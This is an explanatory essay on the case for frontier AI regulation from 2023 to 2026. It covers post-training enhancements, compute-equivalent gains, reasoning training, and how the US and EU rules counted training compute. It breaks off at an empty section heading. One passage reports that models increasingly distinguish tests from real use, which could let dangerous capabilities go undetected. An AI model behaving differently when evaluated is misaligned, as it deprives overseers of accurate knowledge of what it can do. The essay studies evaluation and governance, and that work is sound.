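# Post-training, agents and reasoning models in the case for frontier AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

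## The 2023 argument and the terms needed to follow its revision

Frontier AI regulation covers laws and proposals that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much other AI law governs the use of AI in particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Frontier regulation applies to the model itself or the company that builds it, because a model with broad abilities can reach users whom no sector regulator supervises.

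*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by 24 authors at universities, think tanks and AI companies, was an early full statement of the case. It defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It argued that such capabilities can arrive without anyone having predicted or noticed them, so governments should require testing and other precautions before harm occurs. In 2023 advocates of this capability-surprise argument worried chiefly about what the next, larger training run would produce. By 2026 much of the worry was about finished models becoming more capable after they were tested. To understand how that can happen, readers need to know how developers make these models and what developers or users can still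 change afterwards.

### Making and running a frontier model

A modern language model is a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. Once training ends, the weights are in effect a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes large amounts of data and learns to make predictions, typically of the next word or word fragment in a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

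Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and a reward signal strengthens the tendencies that led to good ones. The reward can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where an answer is verifiably right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some post-training requires very few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model.

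Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this uses. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and more steps use more computation. An operator can often get better answers from the same weights by using more inference compute.

A bare model only turns input into output. To make it act, engineers put a scaffold around it, meaning software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for working in steps. The scaffold gives the model a task, carries out any action the model's output requests, such as searching the web or running code, then returns the result to the model and repeats until the task is finished. An AI agent is a model inside such a loop. In testing, people often call the scaffold a harness.

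A name like "ChatGPT" makes it easy to confuse the model, the system and the developer. GPT-5 is a model, a particular set of weights. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. OpenAI is the developer. It trains the weights, builds the system, decides who gets access to either, and can use both internally before releasing them to the public. Other companies can also build their own systems on a developer's model, for example for customer service. If the developer publishes the weights for download, strangers can build systems that the developer never sees.

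A recent case shows how much the system can matter when the model is held fixed. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9%, for less money, in a second harness that preserved its reasoning state from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

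More reasoning is unlikely to explain the higher score in the second harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. This is a single benchmark of long games in which memory matters a lot, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other tasks.

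An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through a similar change, but its low score was published first. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed a much better result to retained reasoning and condensed context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 7.8% for the official harness and 38.3% for OpenAI's own. That is nearly a fivefold rise, while OpenAI's title describes a tripling, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. The settings were general ones, available to any customer of OpenAI's API. Whether the first test missed a capability or the system later gained one is partly a matter of wording, but anyone who had relied on the first score would have underestimated what a customer could do with the model.

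### The argument, premise by premise

Anderljung and colleagues organised their case around three problems: unexpected capabilities, the difficulty of keeping a deployed model safe, and the speed at which models spread. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Specific capabilities can appear suddenly and without warning, even though a model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation, data and size.
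2. Intensive testing can reveal capabilities that nobody predicted.
3. A developer cannot reliably control what people do with a released model, and often cannot take it back.
4. Therefore each frontier model should undergo an assessment for dangerous capabilities before release, and the result should determine whether and how the developer releases it.

Anderljung and colleagues supported their first premise with language models that had rather abruptly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring and vanish under smoother measures. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing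 outcomes are often the ones that matter, and that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported a tipping point that still appeared under the smoother measures.

The second premise can claim only that tests reveal *some* unexpected capabilities, a limit the 2023 paper acknowledges. Foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models, can attempt so many tasks that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. It also mentions a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction. Finding a dangerous capability therefore justifies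 holding a model back, but failing to find one is only limited evidence that the model has none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability pass undetected.

The third premise makes the argument urgent. If a company could undo a release, it could release a model first and learn from its use. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that gradual release to subsets of users had been a key way of finding out what models can do. But users keep finding prompts that get around safeguards, and copies of models spread. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to receive. Within a week people had posted the weights publicly, against Meta's terms. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to restrict or withdraw, though at the time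 other groups commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years.

The four steps do not establish the need for a law without the authors' further claim that companies' voluntary efforts would not be enough. The authors proposed that governments help to set safety standards, require developers to disclose information and give an authority power to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring licences to deploy or even develop a frontier model. They thought licensing was potentially excessive for the models of 2023 and warranted only for the highest-risk activities. One option they discussed for deciding which models a law should cover was a training-compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the law would apply.

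*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, based a more general case for regulation on two assumptions: that frontier systems pose significant risks and that self-regulation will not reduce those risks to an acceptable level. Neither assumption is about sudden emergence, so the case can survive even if the critics of emergence turn out to be right. The paper also assumed that the risks are poorly understood and evolve quickly. It therefore recommended that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, since specific rules can soon go out of date.

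### Surprise after release was already in the paper

Read only as the four steps above, the 2023 argument treats a model as a finished object with a fixed set of capabilities, some of them hidden. Anderljung and colleagues did not hold that view. Their statement of the unexpected-capabilities problem covers capabilities that arise "both during development and after deployment", and they gave the second kind of surprise a name, post-deployment enhancements, by which they meant modifications to a model after its first release. A table listed five known techniques:

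- fine-tuning, such as training a released model on labelled examples of propaganda so that it detects propaganda better;
- chain-of-thought prompting, which can be as simple as adding "Let's think step by step" to a question;
- external tools, such as a calculator or a search engine;
- automated prompt engineering, in which one uses a language model to generate and search through candidate prompts for the one that works best;
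- foundation model programs, meaning standard software for building a model into a larger program, an early form of what people now call scaffolds.

Only fine-tuning alters the weights. The other four techniques let a user achieve more with the same model the testers assessed, so they would not trigger a rule that reopens an assessment only when the model changes. The second technique, prompting a model to work step by step, also anticipated reasoning models, which developers later trained to work this way without being asked.

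A "post-deployment enhancement" is one made after a model's release. Later writers often use the broader term "post-training enhancement", which covers any technique applied after pre-training that raises performance. The difference matters for policy because testers can examine the effect of a tool or a round of reinforcement learning added before the final assessment, but not the effect of enhancements added after they finish, including ones that nobody had invented when they ran their tests.

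Anderljung and colleagues accounted for that possibility in the release decision by sketching four levels of assessed risk. A model belonged in the lowest level only if severe harm was very unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". The second level was for models in which testers had found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain, perhaps because new fine-tuning methods or a larger surrounding program might change the risk. Their example was an assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but cannot produce new insights. For such a model they suggested careful monitoring and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties, with a possible move to the lowest level after, say, 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk. At the third level, where some uses were dangerous and others safe, developers might have to check customers'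 identities and restrict fine-tuning. At the fourth, the developer should not deploy the model.

They also asked developers to keep assessing models after release. A developer might repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment every three months, accounting for newly discovered enhancements, and again before any large update. It should have channels for reporting incidents, tighten its safeguards if a model moved to a higher risk level, and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. They noted that some of this works only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, a repeated assessment can warn people, but the developer can no longer tighten safeguards or withdraw the model.

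The 2023 paper already recognized, before the argument was revised, that models can improve after testing, but it did not estimate by how much. It gave examples without a common scale such as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement. Without such estimates, a reader could reasonably see the assessment before release as the main safeguard and the repeat assessments as a prudent extra.

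That reading became harder to hold as the sources of progress shifted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computation in initial training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers can apply both to an existing model, and users control some of the computation at the time of use. The report also warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Much of this gap is reassuring, since systems often do worse on messy real tasks than their test scores suggest. The capability-surprise argument depends on cases where systems do better than their scores suggest, which can occur even if scores overstate ability on average.

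The result of a pre-release test applies to one set of weights, inside one scaffold, with a set amount of inference compute, on one date. If the test finds a dangerous capability, that finding stands even if the conditions later change. A negative result may not, because somebody can raise the model's capability after the test by changing the scaffold, allowing more compute or fine-tuning the weights. A regulator who allowed the release therefore has to know how far the earlier result still holds.

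## How much capability post-training was found to add

In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the kinds of improvement that Anderljung and colleagues had listed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), they put published results for post-training enhancements on a common scale, but ran no experiments themselves. Their estimates are rough and now old, but they let regulators try to quantify what had been a general worry about later improvement.

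### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds, which overlap in practice:

- Tool enhancements include WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to answer questions with a web browser from demonstrations by people.
- Prompting enhancements include chain of thought and the addition of a few solved examples to a question.
- Scaffolding enhancements include agents such as LATS, in which the model tries out actions such as testing its own code, reflects on failures and searches through a tree of possible next steps.
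- Solution-choice enhancements produce many candidate answers and pick one. The simplest takes the most common answer. Another uses a second model, a verifier, to score each candidate.
- Data enhancements improve the examples used in fine-tuning. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from detailed explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz are hard to compare, because a point may be much harder to gain on one than on the other. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into compute-equivalent gains, in four steps:

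1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model trained with five times the compute. The definition assumes that developers split their compute between model size and data as efficiently as possible. If they did not, the gain partly reflects the inefficient split.

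Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with about 6.7 billion weights, to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Pre-training had taken about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 260 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 10^19 operations, somewhat under 0.1% of the pre-training compute. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic and on questions about time. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, a little over 20 times as many as Toolformer's pre-training.

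Davidson and colleagues report this gain as "above 20" because nobody carried out step 3 in full, which would have meant training larger and larger models without tools until one matched Toolformer. GPT-3 had 20 times the compute and still scored lower, so the true figure should be higher, by an unknown amount. This assumes that GPT-3 performs about as well as a Toolformer of its size would without tools. The two come from different model families, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge as a source of error, so even the lower bound is uncertain. The gain also depended on the task. On question answering they could show only a gain above 7, and on translation Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it had a translator.

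Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from a curve relating performance to pre-training compute when no small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. In one study, researchers trained a verifier on human judgements of every step in a mathematical solution, whereas earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This raised accuracy by about 8 points. A model with 200 times the pre-training compute had gained 20 points. If accuracy rises by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

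Curves of this kind can also give very inaccurate estimates. Researchers made Minerva by fine-tuning the language model PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. A Minerva with 8 billion weights beat a PaLM with 540 billion on two hard benchmarks, which supports a gain above 67. The fitted curve gave a gain of 1,700 on one of those benchmarks, and 1.2 million when Minerva could also submit the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high.

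The table gives one of their estimates for each kind of enhancement. Running cost is the inference compute for one use, as a multiple of what it was before the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and time | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
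| LATS agent (scaffolding) | above 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers (solution choice) | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Orca, taught by larger models (data) | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures exclude human labour, which was sometimes large. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human labels, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

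### How far to trust the estimates

The chain-of-thought estimate shows how much these numbers depend on the models and tasks tested. The gain above 9 came from the PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. That model performed worse than its compute should have allowed, so the calculation overstated how much extra compute would be needed to match the improvement from prompting. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with another family of models. The gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, and was meaningless on the eighth because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. Part of the drop reflects the choice of tasks, since most of the new ones were less mathematical, but the results still show that a gain above 9 is not a general property of chain of thought.

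Selection also pushes the estimates up. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it does best, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they could calculate for each benchmark. The largest figure in their summary, above 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. That figure is based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is what the training had optimised. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests.

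A very high ratio can also mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test, so almost any improvement looks enormous. The ratio has no meaning when the bare model cannot do the task at all. For example, no amount of pre-training lets a model operate laboratory equipment without a scaffold, so the ratio cannot measure what an agent adds. This is a problem for regulators because long tasks carried out with tools are among those they worry about most.

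The estimates also hold only at the scale of the models tested. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, so a gain measured on a small model may understate the gain at the frontier. Davidson and colleagues did not have enough data to tell how gains combine. Three separate gains of 5 would make 125 if they multiplied. They suspected diminishing returns among enhancements aimed at the same task, but few studies had reported the effects both separately and together. Their highest estimates came from combinations, such as WebGPT with a selection step, which exceeded 220 on a test of truthful answers.

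Most of the estimates compare an enhanced model with one that lacks the enhancement, but a regulator needs to know how much better prompts and scaffolds will get than the ones the testers used. The estimate for the step-by-step verifier comes closer to this, because it measures the improvement over an existing verifier, which was still a factor of about 8. Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques, such as majority voting, might give only one-time gains, while tool use, agents and fine-tuning data still had room to improve. They did not estimate a yearly rate of improvement for a finished model.

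### The case for a safety buffer

The policy argument depends more on the low costs than on the exact gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Few organisations can advance the frontier by pre-training a larger model, but many can pay for an enhancement. Anyone with ordinary access can write a prompt or a scaffold, while fine-tuning requires the weights or a service the developer offers.

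An enhancement can make a model more dangerous by improving its general capability or one hazardous skill. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the first case with an agent that researched a person online and drafted a personalised phishing email, though with several critical mistakes. They illustrate the second with a system that combined copies of GPT-4 with laboratory hardware and synthesised several chemicals.

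Davidson and colleagues recommended that evaluators use the best enhancements available when they test a model for dangerous capabilities, and that everyone treat the result as a lower bound. Developers could then add a safety buffer, so that protective measures such as restricted release begin before measured capability reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which Davidson and colleagues cite, already contained this idea. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached a threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

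The survey does not establish how wide a buffer should be, because compute-equivalent gains on arithmetic or trivia do not convert into steps towards, say, competent help with a weapon. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how the best enhancements improve over time, which would help to set the width. They also thought monitoring could reduce the need for exhaustive testing and a wide buffer, because a developer that had not published a model's weights could watch what customers send to its servers and stop risky enhancements.

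Finally, Davidson and colleagues argued that governance focused on training should extend to enhancements and deployment. A regulator that monitors who uses large quantities of AI chips can find the few companies training frontier models from scratch, but it would not notice somebody using a thousandth of that compute for an enhancement.

### What reasoning training added

The survey predates reasoning models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies the same measure to them. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and probably a descendant of GPT-4o. To match o1 on a set of difficult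 science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

A tenfold gain was no larger than the survey had found for some techniques of 2023, but gains across so many kinds of task were new. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI could compare reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts showed essentially no improvement. Gains were large in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and small or absent in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Because benchmarks tend to have checkable answers, the sample probably overstates the gains from reasoning models.

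Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which allowed a rough split of the gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. Each contributed about half, which for a tenfold gain means about threefold each, because the two factors multiply. Longer thinking also costs the operator more with each use, because it raised the number of tokens the model produced by 10 to 20 times. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, an assumption Epoch AI itself called tea-leaf reading. Epoch AI also warned that its curve leaves out other improvements in training methods and that some models may have seen test questions in training.

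The earlier estimates of how much compute post-training uses are more outdated than the estimates of how much capability it adds. Epoch AI thought reasoning training had most likely added less than 20% to the compute of these early models, an upper limit well above the 1% typical in the earlier survey. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute in 2025 than GPT-4.5 had because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Post-training at a leading company can therefore now be a major expense, though this does not make a new prompt or a small fine-tune by an outsider more expensive.

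Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' score on its combined capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI introduced o1 only in September 2024, and timing alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from reasoning training rather than other changes.

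### Does reinforcement learning create capabilities?

Training that raises a score may have given the model a new ability or may have made an existing one reliable. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate the two with the idea of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation, and training that changes the set itself is creation. (Testers use "elicitation" for their own efforts to bring out a model's best performance. Here it describes an effect of training.)

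Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only elicits existing ones affects what a test before release can achieve. If it only elicits them, testers who sample enough answers could in principle see what later training will make routine, provided they can recognise a correct answer. If it creates new abilities, sampling the model before that training will never show them, so testers would have to carry out the training themselves or leave a safety margin for what it might add.

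Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for elicitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts fell.

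Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. It argues that pass@k should take account of the reasoning as well as the final answer, and that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

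Elicitation can still produce abrupt changes. In the formula that Li and Liu use, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Suppose β is 0.1, and a correct answer starts out a thousand times less likely than a common wrong one but earns one more unit of reward. Training multiplies its odds relative to the wrong answer by e^10, about 22,000, which makes it 22 times more likely. This would look like a new ability to someone who tried the model once before training and once after.

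The clearest evidence that post-training can create new capabilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues converted a little-known puzzle game into a programming language that no model could have seen in pre-training. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because an all-or-nothing reward provides no learning signal until an attempt succeeds. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

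Proponents of the 2023 argument expected this kind of surprise from larger training runs, but here it came from post-training. The setting was artificial, though, and the same research found that trained models coped with harder or recombined versions of familiar tasks but still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found limits, with true gains only on tasks at the edge of what the model could already do, and only where pre-training had left room for improvement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that such gains arise because the training combines simple skills the model already has into chains of reasoning it could not produce before.

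Agents might gain more, since they act on what they find and can build a solution over several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions that required using the result of one search to choose the next, the starting model could solve 77 and the RL-trained model 81, a gain of five questions and a loss of one. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so a gain of five is not far above the apparent noise. Training the model to imitate expert examples of the same training questions instead reduced the number of search questions it could solve from 77 to 73, which suggests that the model's own exploration mattered.

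*KARL* (2026) also reports that search agents learned to solve prompts they had failed in all 16 earlier attempts. But these prompts came from the training data, and the starting models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed many more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

Evidence from the internal features of a small model also supports the elicitation view. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a short training run mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. When they strengthened those features directly in the model from before the run, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the level that training had reached, but the share of correct answers in any format hardly changed. The untrained version of a related model, given up to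 64 attempts at each problem, solved all 29 problems that training had "fixed". A much longer run did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy in any format from 30% to 41%.

The experiments suggest that short training on familiar problems usually elicits abilities a model already has, and that longer training, partial credit or a task that rewards exploration can create new ones. Most of the experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and they cannot show which effect the training runs of leading companies have. Testers therefore cannot rely on repeated sampling to reveal everything that later training might add.

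Fine-tuning on the outputs of a stronger model, known as distillation, is a less disputed way to extend what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its starting model at every number of attempts they tried. Distillation cannot raise the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it can improve an older model with public weights whenever a stronger one appears. How dangerous the older model may become therefore depends partly on models developed after its release.

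## How the first rules treated models that change after training, 2023–2024

Between October 2023 and September 2024, the US president issued a rule for frontier models, the European Union adopted another, and California's legislature passed a third. All three used training compute to decide which models to cover, and only the EU's remains. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. California's governor vetoed the state bill. The version of the EU law dated 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps the original threshold of 10^25 operations.

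Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then spends another 1% on post-training that brings a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The total rises to 8.08 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. On the tests where the gain holds, the model performs like an unenhanced one trained with 8 × 10^25, far above the threshold. Each rule therefore needed a way to deal with models that improve while their operation count barely rises, and also with covered models that improve after their developers have tested them.

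### Why lawmakers counted training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out a detailed case for using training compute as the measure. A regulator who wants precautions in place during training cannot use test results or user numbers, because neither exists yet. But a developer can estimate training compute beforehand from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. The EU law also relies on companies being able to predict their compute. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, companies are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because such training takes considerable planning.

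Compute is also easy to measure and hard to manipulate. A developer can often raise or lower a benchmark score without changing much else, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design.

The measure also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies at the time made the models that the EU threshold was meant to cover.

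More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They wanted regulators to use compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards a developer needed. For problems such as discrimination in hiring or breaches of copyright, they wanted rules that applied regardless of compute.

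Heim and Koessler cited Davidson and colleagues' estimates of post-training gains but still advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. The scaling laws that justify a compute threshold relate performance to pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring and reporting every version would burden far more companies.

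They proposed other ways to account for later improvement. Regulators should set the threshold based on what enhanced systems such as ChatGPT can do, and could lower it by about an order of magnitude to leave a safety margin for better techniques. Developers should apply fine-tuning and other enhancements when they test a model, and test enhanced versions again periodically and whenever the changes amount to a new model family.

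A buffer of that size covers a tenfold gain. Epoch AI estimated about that much gain from reasoning training, so this technique alone could have used up the buffer. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's forecast that enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They also warned that compute would become a worse guide if pre-training came to matter less, although they expected any such change to be gradual. Their point that fine-tuning costs little is less accurate now that leading companies spend heavily on post-training.

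### The US executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered large general-purpose models that showed high performance at seriously dangerous tasks, or that "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. Such models were covered even if they had built-in safeguards against misuse. The drafters had evidently considered modification, and a policy passage reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024) mentioned monitoring after deployment and resilience against "dangerous modifications".

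The duty to report used a much simpler test. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined other technical conditions, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences. Developers did not have to report a model below the relevant threshold, however easily someone could make it dangerous. The Secretary had to update the conditions regularly, but the order included no procedure for covering an individual model that had improved.

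Companies above the threshold had to inform the government "on an ongoing basis" about training, about who held the model weights and how they protected them, and about the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a company improved a covered model and tested it again, it had to report the new results. The order did not require the new test or make release depend on the result. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies into testing anyway, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

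There was little time to see how this would work under the order. Heim and Koessler wrote that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Schuett and colleagues likewise described the order's reporting requirements as aimed at systems more advanced than any that existed at the time.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold ten times lower than the US one. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks. The provision has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Unlike the US threshold, the EU's was low enough to include models that already existed. By July 2024, one developer had officially reported a model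 above it, Inflection-2, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

The Act's approach to counting compute was the opposite of Heim and Koessler's. Recital 111 includes computation used to improve the model "prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. A long run of reinforcement learning before release can therefore push a model over the threshold. A fine-tune that uses little compute will rarely do so, as in the example of 8.08 × 10^24 operations, and a new prompt or scaffold adds nothing to the count. The recital does not make clear how to treat training after release.

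However, the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer above it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, an option that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model below it can still qualify if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. The EU could therefore cover an individual model that post-training had made unusually capable, which neither American text allowed. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and it could not rely on the developer's operation count for that.

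Once a model is covered, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. Several of these duties continue after release. The Act left most of the detail, including how soon a developer must retest an improved model, to codes of practice that did not yet exist when the law passed. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

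### Retesting intervals in company policies

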